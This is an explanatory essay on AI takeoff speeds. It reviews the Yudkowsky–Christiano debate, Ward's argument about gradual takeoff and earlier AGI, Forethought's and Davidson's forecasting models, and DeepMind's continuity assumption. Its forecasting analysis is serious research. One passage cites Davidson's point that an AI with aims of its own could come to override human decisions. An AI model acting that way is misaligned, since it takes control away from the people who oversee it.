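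Both arguments hold up, but they support less than Yudkowsky and Christiano want. The human case shows that a small change in design can have an enormous effect, but a single case can't show that AI developers will come across such a change late and all at once. Christiano's reply explains why evolution could leave a large improvement unused for millions of years, but developers can find an improvement early only if they know where to look. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the analogy shouldn't carry much weight.

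The same essay also shows that the analogy is little help in predicting dates. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in the 1950s, is about one year. An AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output in that year, so takeoff would be "fast" by Christiano's test. But the essay calls the comparison forced, and there is no reason to expect AI research to keep evolution's proportions.

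### AlphaGo and crowded fields

The question of whether developers know where to look also divides the two men over AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky regards it as a clear break in the trend. It was far better at Go than earlier programs, though it contained little that was new.

Christiano thought the jump in Go amounted to only a few years of progress, and he was still arguing this when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion later that month. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, and he expected a sudden increase in money and staff to produce a sudden improvement. On this account, progress in Go could be smooth relative to research spending and still jump over time. He did not expect a similar jump with AGI, because companies would already be spending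 so much that no newcomer could multiply the total.

Yudkowsky replied that high total spending does not rule out a sudden jump if the money is going to the wrong approaches. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with everyone working on ways to travel, but few of those people were trying to build an aeroplane. In AI, one group might spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano's view depends on there being no such neglected approach, which Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year.

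The general record of technology favours Christiano on this point. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to make a large jump than other technologies, for which such jumps are extremely rare, though it treats the question as open. That finding is about measures of technical progress, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument that steady technical progress can have sudden effects.

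### What has happened since

Christiano complained throughout the debate that Yudkowsky claimed credit for predicting surprises without saying in advance what would happen. They later found one question to which they assigned different probabilities: whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano 4 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

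The gold medal was at least four times as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, so it is evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden gains in ability, but it is only one outcome. It is also weak evidence about the economy, because Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

Other evidence favours Christiano. He predicted that AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic looks like an early form of the stage Christiano described, although it is uncertain and covers only one company.

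So far AI has sped up AI research gradually, as Christiano expected, but without the economic growth that his definition of a "slow" takeoff requires. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true. It may be too soon to expect this growth, because neither of them said how long it should take to appear.

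### Seventy percent or eighty-five

In the discussion under the published debate, Christiano said he still put the chance of a "fast" takeoff, by his output-doubling test, at about 30 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he put it at about 70 percent. Elsewhere, Christiano gave the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance.

Kokotajlo then said that his 70 percent used the intuitive meaning of takeoff speed, and that his answer on the output-doubling test would be about 85 percent. His view of the future was the same in both cases. The difference implies that he gave at least a 15 percent chance to futures whose label depends on which meaning is used, which fits his argument that output is a poor guide to how much warning people will have. The list of mirror images had compared answers to two different questions. Using the output-doubling test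 for both men widened the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 55.

Kokotajlo took his reasons for the higher figure from Rob Bensinger, who had taken part in the original debate and was trying to describe Yudkowsky's view. Bensinger pointed out that a "slow" takeoff on the output test needs many things to go right. AI has to become good enough to double the economy in four years without leading to superintelligence in that time. Superintelligence must not arrive first by another route. Companies have to build the weaker AI and apply it across many industries, and regulators have to let them. If there were seven such conditions, each with an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all seven holding would be only 21 percent.

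The list is unreliable as a calculation, because some of the conditions may be close to certain once others hold, and any forecast can look improbable if it is split into enough steps. One of Bensinger's conditions is that output doubles in a single year at all. If it never does, takeoff is neither "slow" nor "fast" on Christiano's test, so a low chance of "slow" doesn't have to mean a high chance of "fast". Another participant allowed for other outcomes when guessing Yudkowsky's odds at 5 percent slow, 80 percent fast and 15 percent something else.

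Kokotajlo also connected takeoff speed with dates. He thought that if superintelligence was less than ten years away, there was too little time for the AI industry to mature or for world output to double over four years first. This follows from Christiano's heading, since a gradual takeoff that leads to superintelligence in 2030 has to be changing the world well before then. In 2021 Kokotajlo saw no sign that such change was about to start. He trusted the arguments for an early date more than those for a slow takeoff, so he stopped expecting a slow takeoff.

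Christiano agreed that AI arriving within ten years would mean a faster takeoff than he otherwise expected, probably lasting about a year and very likely more than two months. But he did not think the arguments for such an early date were strong enough to justify a 20 percent chance.

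## The claim that a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner

Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means earlier change holds if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way. Francis Rhys Ward (2022), in *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, goes further and argues that AGI itself will arrive sooner if takeoff is gradual. He holds fixed the difficulty of AGI, meaning the total research needed to build it, and argues that this research will be completed sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one.

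Ward takes his definition of "gradual" from Christiano's output test, but his argument depends on a simpler question, whether AI becomes useful before it reaches the threshold for explosive growth, such as the ability to improve itself repeatedly. In a gradual takeoff it does, and early systems speed up AI research directly. They also earn money, which attracts more funding, researchers and computing power. As AI takes over other jobs, more people are free to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI is worth little until it crosses the threshold, so research continues at its old pace.

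Suppose AGI needs 20 research-years, where one research-year is the progress people make in a year without help from AI. In a sudden takeoff, they work at that rate throughout and reach AGI after 20 years. In a gradual takeoff, early AI doubles the rate after year 10. The first 10 research-years take 10 years and the other 10 take five, so AGI arrives after 15 years.

More generally, if AGI needs *D* research-years and the rate rises to *m* times its old level after *s* years, AGI arrives after

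*s* + (*D* − *s*)/*m* years.

That is (*D* − *s*)(1 − 1/*m*) years sooner than it would have come without help.

| AI starts to help after | Rate of research from then on | AGI arrives after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 20 years | none |
| 18 years | 10 | 18.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 1.33 | 17.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 2 | 15 years | 5 years |
| 5 years | 2 | 12.5 years | 7.5 years |

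Even a very large speedup hardly changes the arrival date if it comes just before AGI, because little work is left to speed up. A tenfold speedup that starts in year 18, with two research-years of work left, saves less time than a speedup of one third that starts in year 10.

Ward makes the same point with a graph of the rate of research over time, which he credits to Rob Kirk. The area under the line is the total research done. Both worlds need the same area to reach AGI, so the one with the higher line gets there first.

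*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point without the condition about difficulty. It observes that a "slow takeoff" is in some sense bound to be faster, because its curve is higher at every point when the two graphs are superimposed. But that depends on which date the two worlds share, as it did for Christiano and Yudkowsky, and commenters on Ward's post disagreed about what to hold fixed.

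### What to hold fixed

Ward's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", which didn't mention difficulty. One commenter called that title very misleading, since one person can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. Ward agreed and changed the title.

The same commenter also objected to the phrase "all else being equal", which appeared near the top of the post. Two worlds with different takeoffs will differ in many ways, and it isn't obvious which of them should count as "else". In the 20-research-year example, the choice changes the answer:

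- If total research effort is the same each year, including the work AI does, AI can only replace people and not add to them. AGI takes 20 years in both worlds.
- If only human effort is the same, early AI adds to it, and AGI takes 15 years in the gradual world.
- If investors follow the same rules in both worlds when they decide where to put their money, useful AI will also attract more people. Should that double the rate a second time after year 10, AGI would take 12.5 years.

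Ward's mechanism needs one of the last two.

Another commenter argued that the result can reverse even if AGI is equally difficult in both worlds. They assumed that AI half as difficult as AGI would arrive in the same year, *Y*, in both. In the sudden world, AGI follows immediately, so it also arrives in year *Y*. In the gradual world, the second half takes longer, so AGI would arrive at 1.5*Y* without help from early AI and 1.25*Y* with it, which is still later than in the sudden world. When the commenter instead assumed that AGI would arrive at *Y* in both worlds without such help, the help brought it forward to 0.5*Y* in the gradual world, consistent with Ward's claim.

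The figure of 1.25*Y* doesn't follow from the commenter's assumptions. They assume early AI moves the halfway point from *Y* to 0.5*Y*. The rest of the work would have taken 0.5*Y* without help, and help shouldn't make it take longer, so AGI should arrive by *Y*. Weaker help does produce the reversal. If the halfway point moves only to 0.9*Y* and the remaining work takes 0.4*Y*, AGI arrives at 1.3*Y*.

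This reversal is possible because the commenter uses "difficulty" to mean a level of capability, not an amount of research. If *Y* is 20 years, AGI takes 20 research-years in the sudden world and 30 in the gradual one. The gradual world is therefore harder in Ward's sense, so it is not a counterexample. But the commenter's comparison makes sense for some forecasters. Someone who can estimate when halfway-capable AI will arrive, perhaps by extending current trends, but doesn't know how much work would remain, should hold that date fixed. A gradual takeoff would then usually mean later AGI.

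Another commenter suggested restating the claim as "faster growth before takeoff means earlier AGI, for any given difficulty". Someone replied that this was almost trivial, and that the original wording sounded deeper because it blurred this version with a more interesting one that may be false. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, since a world that does the same work at a higher rate must finish sooner. But it is not trivial whether early AI will raise that rate, or by how much.

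In a 2026 forecast update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubles the speed of coding at leading AI companies. He thought a gain of only 4 percent was roughly a lower bound. In Anthropic's surveys, its staff estimated a speedup of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The forecasters think the staff probably overestimate the speedup, and the earlier survey covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool.

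Coding is only part of research, so research speeds up less than coding does. If coding were half of the work, doubling its speed would make research a third faster. In the 20-research-year example, that speedup, starting at year 10, brings AGI forward by two and a half years.

### Money that buys nothing, and AGI tomorrow

Ward's effect could also be much smaller if AI research can't use any more resources. One commenter pointed out that a gradual takeoff won't bring AGI sooner if investment would already be saturated under a sudden takeoff, because revenue from early AI would then add nothing. Investors might be so confident about AGI that they already give laboratories as much money as the laboratories can usefully spend, even though current AI earns little.

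If research were saturated, more money and staff wouldn't speed it up, but AI still could by doing some of the work. This speedup would also stop if research depended on something AI workers can't supply, such as computers for experiments. In the extreme case, AGI would take 20 years in both worlds, so a gradual takeoff would lose its advantage but wouldn't delay AGI.

Partial saturation is more likely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows for the possibility that automating AI research could speed up progress, while limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy could slow it down. Some of these limits take a long time to lift. A new chip factory takes years to build, so money that arrives two years before AGI may come too late to increase the chip supply by then.

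Stefan Schubert raised another objection by asking what would happen if a sudden takeoff produced AGI tomorrow. A gradual takeoff couldn't be finished by then, so he suggested that, at that level of difficulty, a gradual takeoff doesn't bring AGI sooner.

The reply was that AGI is harder to build in one of Schubert's two worlds than in the other. In his sudden world people already know enough to build it, and in his gradual world they don't, which is part of the reason takeoff is gradual. Ward agreed. In the formula, AGI tomorrow means that *D* is almost zero, so no work is left for early AI to speed up. A commenter who had criticised Ward on other grounds thought the comparison might have no answer, because no gradual world reaches AGI that early.

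Schubert was right that the earliest dates are possible only with a sudden takeoff, at least if "gradual" has its economic meaning. One commenter read Christiano's test as requiring each doubling of output to take at least a quarter as long as the one before. At today's growth rate, the next doubling would then take more than five years and the one after it more than one and a quarter. On this reading, a gradual takeoff can't double output in less than a year until more than six years from now.

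Economic output may also be a poor sign of whether takeoff is gradual in the sense Ward's mechanism needs. Another participant argued that laboratories whose models improve very quickly have little reason to stop and sell them, since better ones will soon replace them. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal while adding little to the economy. Someone who replied in the thread preferred definitions based on capabilities. Ward's post offers one, in which takeoff is gradual if capabilities double over four years before they first double in one year, but it doesn't specify how to measure a doubling.

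Schubert also noticed a passage that seemed to contradict the title. Ward had written that people can, without contradiction, expect a takeoff that is both gradual and late, probably because they think each improvement in AI is hard to make. That suggests gradual takeoffs and late arrival are correlated.

Ward replied that he had used "long timelines" to mean both "late by the standards of other forecasters" and "later than AGI would have arrived in the same world with a sudden takeoff". If improvements are hard, AGI will probably be late in the first sense. But a sudden takeoff would be impossible in such a world, he said, so a gradual one would still come sooner than never. This doesn't help his case, because a world where a sudden takeoff is impossible has no sudden-takeoff date to compare with the gradual one.

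If Ward is right that hard improvements lead to both a late AGI and a gradual takeoff, though, difficulty affects the kind of takeoff as well as the date. He also accepted that a very low threshold for explosive growth would make AGI early and takeoff sudden, because AI would cross the threshold before companies had put earlier systems to use.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

A gradual takeoff can bring AGI sooner, however hard AGI is to build, and still be a sign that AGI is far away. An invented example with two levels of difficulty shows how.

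| | Wait for AGI if takeoff is sudden | Wait if takeoff is gradual | Chance that takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 10 years | 8 years | 20% |
| AGI is hard | 40 years | 30 years | 80% |

In both rows, AGI arrives sooner with a gradual takeoff, by two years if AGI is easy and by ten if it is hard. Suppose that easy and hard are equally likely. Then out of 100 worlds, 50 are easy, 10 with a gradual takeoff and 40 with a sudden one. The other 50 are hard, 40 with a gradual takeoff and 10 with a sudden one.

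The average wait in the 50 gradual worlds is

(10 × 8 + 40 × 30)/50 = 25.6 years.

In the 50 sudden worlds it is

(40 × 10 + 10 × 40)/50 = 16 years.

Gradual takeoffs now appear to bring AGI almost ten years later. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it comes from pooling the hard and easy worlds. Four fifths of the gradual worlds are hard and four fifths of the sudden worlds are easy, so the gap between the averages mostly reflects difficulty. Similarly, a hospital that treats the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if any given patient would be more likely to survive there.

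The averages measure something different from the rows of the table. If someone could make every takeoff sudden, the average wait for AGI would be 25 years. Making every takeoff gradual would reduce it to 19, bringing AGI six years sooner on average. But the average over all 100 worlds as they stand is 20.8 years, and a forecaster who learns that takeoff will be gradual should raise that estimate to 25.6. The estimate rises because the news makes a hard world more likely, not because a gradual takeoff delays AGI.

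The averages can reverse even if the link between difficulty and the kind of takeoff is weaker than in the table. If takeoff is gradual in half of the easy worlds and half of the hard ones, there is no link, and the average time to AGI is 19 years with a gradual takeoff and 25 with a sudden one. If takeoff is gradual in 40 percent of easy worlds and 60 percent of hard ones, the averages are 21.2 and 22 years. At 30 and 70 percent, the gradual average is the longer one, at 23.4 years compared with 19.

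Forecasters' observations so far can strengthen the link. In an easy world with a gradual takeoff, AI should be visibly useful several years before AGI. If it isn't, many of those worlds are ruled out, and most of the remaining gradual worlds are hard. An easy world with a sudden takeoff would show few signs until just before AGI, so a lack of visibly useful AI is much weaker evidence against it. If this evidence ruled out half of the 10 easy gradual worlds and nothing else, the average wait given a gradual takeoff would rise from 25.6 to 27.6 years. Kokotajlo changed his mind in 2021 by the same reasoning. The speedups AI companies now report make an early, gradual takeoff more plausible than it was then.

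### Why late AGI may mean a slower takeoff

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, appears to contradict Ward because it says takeoff will probably be slower if AGI comes late. The note is about when efforts to make AI go well would do the most good. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and expects progress after that point to be slower in each later world.

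One of Forethought's reasons is the link Ward described to Schubert. If each improvement in AI is harder, costs more or takes longer, AGI will come later and takeoff will be slower. In the 100 invented worlds, AGI arrives within ten years only if it is easy and after thirty or more only if it is hard. Takeoff is therefore gradual in 20 percent of the early cases and 80 percent of the late ones. Forethought's judgement and Ward's would both be right about these worlds. Tom Davidson's forecasting model also produces a faster takeoff when AGI takes less computation to train.

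Forethought's other reason is that AI can improve itself through several feedback loops, which run at different speeds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three:

- AI writes better software for AI. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months.
- AI designs better chips. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and make enough of the chips to matter, which takes many months.
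- AI and robots build more chips. New factories take years.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over this work in the same order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have all the data they need to automate it. Chip design depends on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production requires advanced robots. If software improvements are enough to cause an explosion of progress, the explosion could therefore come early and be very fast. If they aren't, it depends on the slower loops, so it comes later and takes longer.

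In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues address an apparent contradiction much like the one between Ward and Forethought. Better chip design can only speed up AI progress, yet they expect an explosion that relies on it to be less sudden than one driven by software alone. They explain that they are comparing a world where software alone is enough for an explosion with a world where it isn't. Adding a feedback loop to either world would still make progress faster.

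Ward and Forethought also mean different periods by "takeoff". Ward focuses on what AI can do before it reaches the threshold for explosive growth, and Forethought on what happens after AI research is fully automated. If AI were very useful for twenty years before full automation and then improved enormously in six months, Ward would call the takeoff gradual and Forethought would call it fast. The invented worlds have one label for both periods, which makes sense only if difficulty lengthens both.

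Planned Obsolescence, the blog that first published *Not all short timelines are created equal*, also separates date from speed, by comparing a "fast" and a "slow" takeoff that both start in mid-2028, when AI can automate all the intellectual work of science. A footnote explains that the shared date is only for illustration, and that anyone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later.

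Ward asks how a more gradual takeoff would change the date of AGI if the difficulty of building it stayed the same. The relevant evidence is how much AI speeds up research today, how investors respond when AI becomes useful, and whether laboratories can turn extra money into faster progress. If AI made coding ten times faster but research no faster, because a shortage of computing power held up experiments, a gradual takeoff would bring AGI hardly any sooner.

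Forethought asks what a late date would suggest about the speed of the takeoff that follows. Researchers can't check this by counting cases, since there is only one world to observe, but they can study the difficulty that is supposed to affect both date and speed. Progress from a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. For software and chip design together they say about 75 percent, and for all three loops about 90 percent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war. Firm evidence that each doubling of software research yields well under one doubling of output would make a late and slow explosion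 more likely.

Spare hardware could have the opposite effect from difficulty, making a later takeoff faster. The longer the world waits for a missing idea, the more spare hardware it may have when the idea arrives, and so the bigger the jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, partly because there would be less spare hardware. Forethought's judgement therefore depends on difficulty having a stronger effect than spare hardware, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to be sure.

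## Davidson's model: from 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Forethought expects a late AGI to bring a slower takeoff, and Tom Davidson's economic model quantifies a similar link between arrival date and takeoff speed. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a central estimate of three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes a website where readers can enter their own assumptions.

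### What "could readily automate" covers

Davidson's percentages are shares of economic value, with each task weighted by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber looking at a leak and deciding what to do, but not the physical part, such as tightening the pipe. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so AI that automated 20 percent of the work would add about $10 trillion a year.

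AI "could readily" automate a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year by treating them as a priority, whether or not they do so. Suppose AI could draft contracts more cheaply than lawyers after six months of work on a firm's software and procedures. Contract drafting would count towards the 20 percent even if every firm refused to use the AI, but not if the changes took five years. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. If the world could run only one copy of an AI that was able to do half of all tasks, that AI couldn't automate them.

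Actual adoption could take much longer. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, provided it does what people intend. Workers and companies that stand to lose will resist, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to machines. But if an AI with aims of its own became able to override human decisions, its impact could rise faster than its abilities had.

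The choice of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could take AI past 5 percent of tasks, and at 50 percent it might already be transforming the world. His end milestone is close to the point where Bostrom starts measuring takeoff. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down, and his three years don't include that period.

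In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson discusses several other measures, including the time for world economic growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year, the successive doubling times of output that Christiano uses, and the time between AI doubling the world's mental output and multiplying it by ten. He reports some of these, but he trusts forecasts of ability more than forecasts of growth, because a growth forecast needs a forecast of ability plus assumptions about regulation, equipment and the work of fitting AI into businesses. Those obstacles differ between fields. Regulation, for example, might keep AI out of most goods and services but not out of software research. Output can also stop rising in step with ability. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might fall well short of doubling output if there were no extra machinery for them to use.

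Nobody can directly measure the share of tasks that AI could automate, and Davidson concedes that such measures may turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". He also thinks AI's impact is probably the more important question, but he chose the measure he could forecast better. Kokotajlo preferred to measure what he cared about most, even though that measure was vaguer.

### Distance divided by speed

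The model works out the length of takeoff like the length of a journey. The distance is in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm can train an equally good AI with half as many arithmetic operations, each operation counts double. The effective compute in the largest training run is

money spent on computation × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

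Davidson's calculation then has three steps:

1. Estimate the gap, meaning how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20 percent of them. His central guess is 10,000 times, or four factors of ten.
2. Estimate how quickly people will increase effective compute by spending more on training, chips and research.
3. At each moment, work out which tasks AI can now do, and let it do them in AI research, chip research and the wider economy. Effective compute then grows faster, AI can do more tasks, and the calculation repeats until it can do them all.

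If effective compute grows at a steady rate of one factor of ten a year, it takes four years to grow by four factors of ten. At two factors of ten a year, it takes two years.

Automation speeds up progress during the takeoff. Suppose the first tenfold increase takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the previous one. The four increases then take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75 years, compared with eight years at the original speed. The first increase takes more than half of the total time, and the last takes three months.

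Davidson's own estimates changed in a similar way as he added detail. He first estimated that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last about eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment raised this to about 12 years, and adding AI's help cut it to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff is faster in the simulations partly because the median gap in effective compute is only 3.3 orders of magnitude, and partly because some simulations assume that AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

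In the model, AI frees people to concentrate on the tasks it can't do. AIs may also do far more of their own tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit how much this adds. Davidson puts the combined gain at 2 to 8 times when AI does half the tasks, and 4 to about 60 times when it does three quarters.

In the model, investors also "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI computing power that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Raising this share can get a company through part of the gap very quickly, but it can only be done once.

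Davidson was very unsure about the size of the gap, and thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as big as the one for GPT-2. He guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make the gap 300 × 300, or 90,000 times.

Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. A brain 10 percent bigger goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extends that relationship, in an extrapolation he calls heroic, to get 120 extra points for a brain ten times as big. That seems enough to go from doing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Training an AI model ten times as big might take 10 to 100 times as much computation.

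But this comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, and AI is far better at some tasks than at others. The companion post points out that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. If AI passes 20 percent with methods like these, the gap between 20 and 100 percent could be very wide. On the other hand, the tasks in a job depend on one another, and companies normally take decades to reorganise work around a partial replacement. If there is no time for that, an AI may have to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it can readily do a fifth of it.

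AI needed decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to doubt any forecast in which it crosses the same range in most paid work in under ten years. Davidson takes this evidence seriously, but suggests that progress in paid work could be faster because those games attracted less investment, AI did not speed up the research, and the range among professionals is much narrower than the range that includes amateurs. These differences don't settle the matter, and the figure of 10,000 is a compromise between conflicting kinds of evidence.

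### The same forecast on two clocks

Davidson's final probabilities are his own judgements. He started from the simulations and adjusted for things the model leaves out. He gives the probabilities in the companion post, on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff from 20 to 100 percent | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
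| Tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if his median estimate for training AGI were 10³¹ operations, not 10³⁶ | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The top two rows describe the same view of the future. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, partly because the people building AI already know the job. AI should therefore be able to do 20 percent of AI research before it can do 20 percent of all work. The research clock starts when AI is speeding up progress only a little. By the time the economy's clock starts, AI might be able to do 40 percent of AI research and make that research run 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI.

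For example, AI might be able to do 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2030 and 20 percent of economic tasks at the start of 2032. If it could do all research tasks by the start of 2035 and all economic tasks by the middle of that year, takeoff would last five years in research and three and a half in the economy. Takeoff would be slower in research even though it finished there first. Two people who disagree only about which tasks to count could therefore give different odds of a three-year takeoff, such as 50 percent and 30 percent.

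AI may already be able to automate 20 percent of AI research, the point where Davidson's model starts measuring takeoff. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies that AI alone has made progress there about 1.8 times as fast. Davidson expected a speedup of that size when AI could automate about 40 percent of AI research. The bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, would correspond to about 20 percent. This conversion is rough and covers only one company, and it doesn't show how much of the rest of the economy AI could automate.

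### Easier AGI comes earlier and faster

The last row of the table shows the effect of assuming that AGI is easier to train. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ operations. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median of 10³¹, which is 100,000 times less computation, the typical date for AI able to automate everything moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

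Takeoff is shorter if AGI is close, for two reasons. First, AI that can do 20 percent of tasks falls between today's AI and AGI, so it can't be far from AGI either. Second, if takeoff starts early, the largest training run probably still uses a small share of the world's AI computing power, so companies can raise that share quickly. Conversely, Davidson found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ operations.

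The model also supports Ward's claim about AGI of a given difficulty. In the companion post, Davidson reports that when he held difficulty fixed and shortened takeoff by two years, AGI's arrival date moved three years later.

The reason is that a narrower gap puts the start milestone closer to AGI. If AGI needs 10³⁶ operations, AI that can do 20 percent of tasks needs 10³² with a 10,000-fold gap and 10³⁴ with a 100-fold gap. With the narrower gap, useful AI arrives much later and has less time to speed up research. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of tasks in 2037 and all of them in 2040. By Davidson's rule of thumb, a one-year takeoff would end in 2043, three years later, so it would start in 2042 instead of 2037, a delay of five years.

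### Smooth by construction

Davidson's model can't test whether progress will be smooth, because it assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute. It interpolates between the training requirements for 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks. No simulation includes a new idea that suddenly makes AI far more capable, so the lack of such jumps in the results isn't evidence against them.

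What the model can show is how fast a smooth takeoff might be. Ten years before AI could automate every cognitive task, the median doubling time for world output in Davidson's simulations is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years five years before, 2.4 years two years before and 0.7 years one year before. (The model ignores delays in adopting AI, so he considers these growth rates too high.)

The writer Scott Alexander, who reviewed the model in 2023, admitted that he had mistakenly called this kind of takeoff "slow" because it was gradual. He compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points around it but the descent is still terrifying.

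Davidson added the possibility of jumps by hand. He put the chance of a takeoff in less than a year at about 15 percent if progress is smooth. He raised this to 25 percent overall, mostly because a jump could carry AI across a wide gap at once. He gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The 25 percent includes short takeoffs with and without jumps, so the 15 percent is the relevant figure for how likely a smooth takeoff is to last less than a year.

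Davidson agrees with Christiano that takeoff will probably be continuous, but he doubts that it will be slow. His best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that a couple of doublings of world output will take a third or a quarter as long as the doubling before. That puts his forecast close to Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff, which is a quarter.

### What became of the dates

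Davidson's dates for AGI are now mainly of historical interest, and sources quote several different ones. The median of his main simulations was 2043. A single run with his best guess for every input gave 2044 and a five-year takeoff. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page that accompanies the model, gives medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, probably from a different version of the simulations. Later accounts often give 2040. This may be because Davidson's best-guess date moved about five years earlier when he assumed that companies could make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI more time to think. These differences are small compared with the model's uncertainty, since it gave a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving by 2029 and a 20 percent chance of it arriving after 2070.

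By 2026 even 2043 looked late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that Davidson's model and the 2020 forecast it extended, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, were close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Both assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and had said she spent the least time on this part of her forecast. Davidson used her figure but called it conservative, and warned that a higher one would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff.

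In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which then gave a date of about 2030 for AGI. Faster growth in effective compute moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, although Alexander credits the new measurements for the change. The rest of the shift came from Crox's judgement that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research, which implied a much lower training requirement for AGI, about 2 × 10³² operations.

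The new inputs shorten takeoff too. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.9 years without any help from AI, about half the eight years in Davidson's original calculation.

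## Google DeepMind's assumption of smooth progress: smooth against what?

Davidson's model assumes that AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute. Google DeepMind relies on a similar assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", in its plan for building AGI safely, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). Shah and colleagues expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, relative to the computation, data and research effort that developers put in. They don't assume that progress will be smooth over time, and they think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react.

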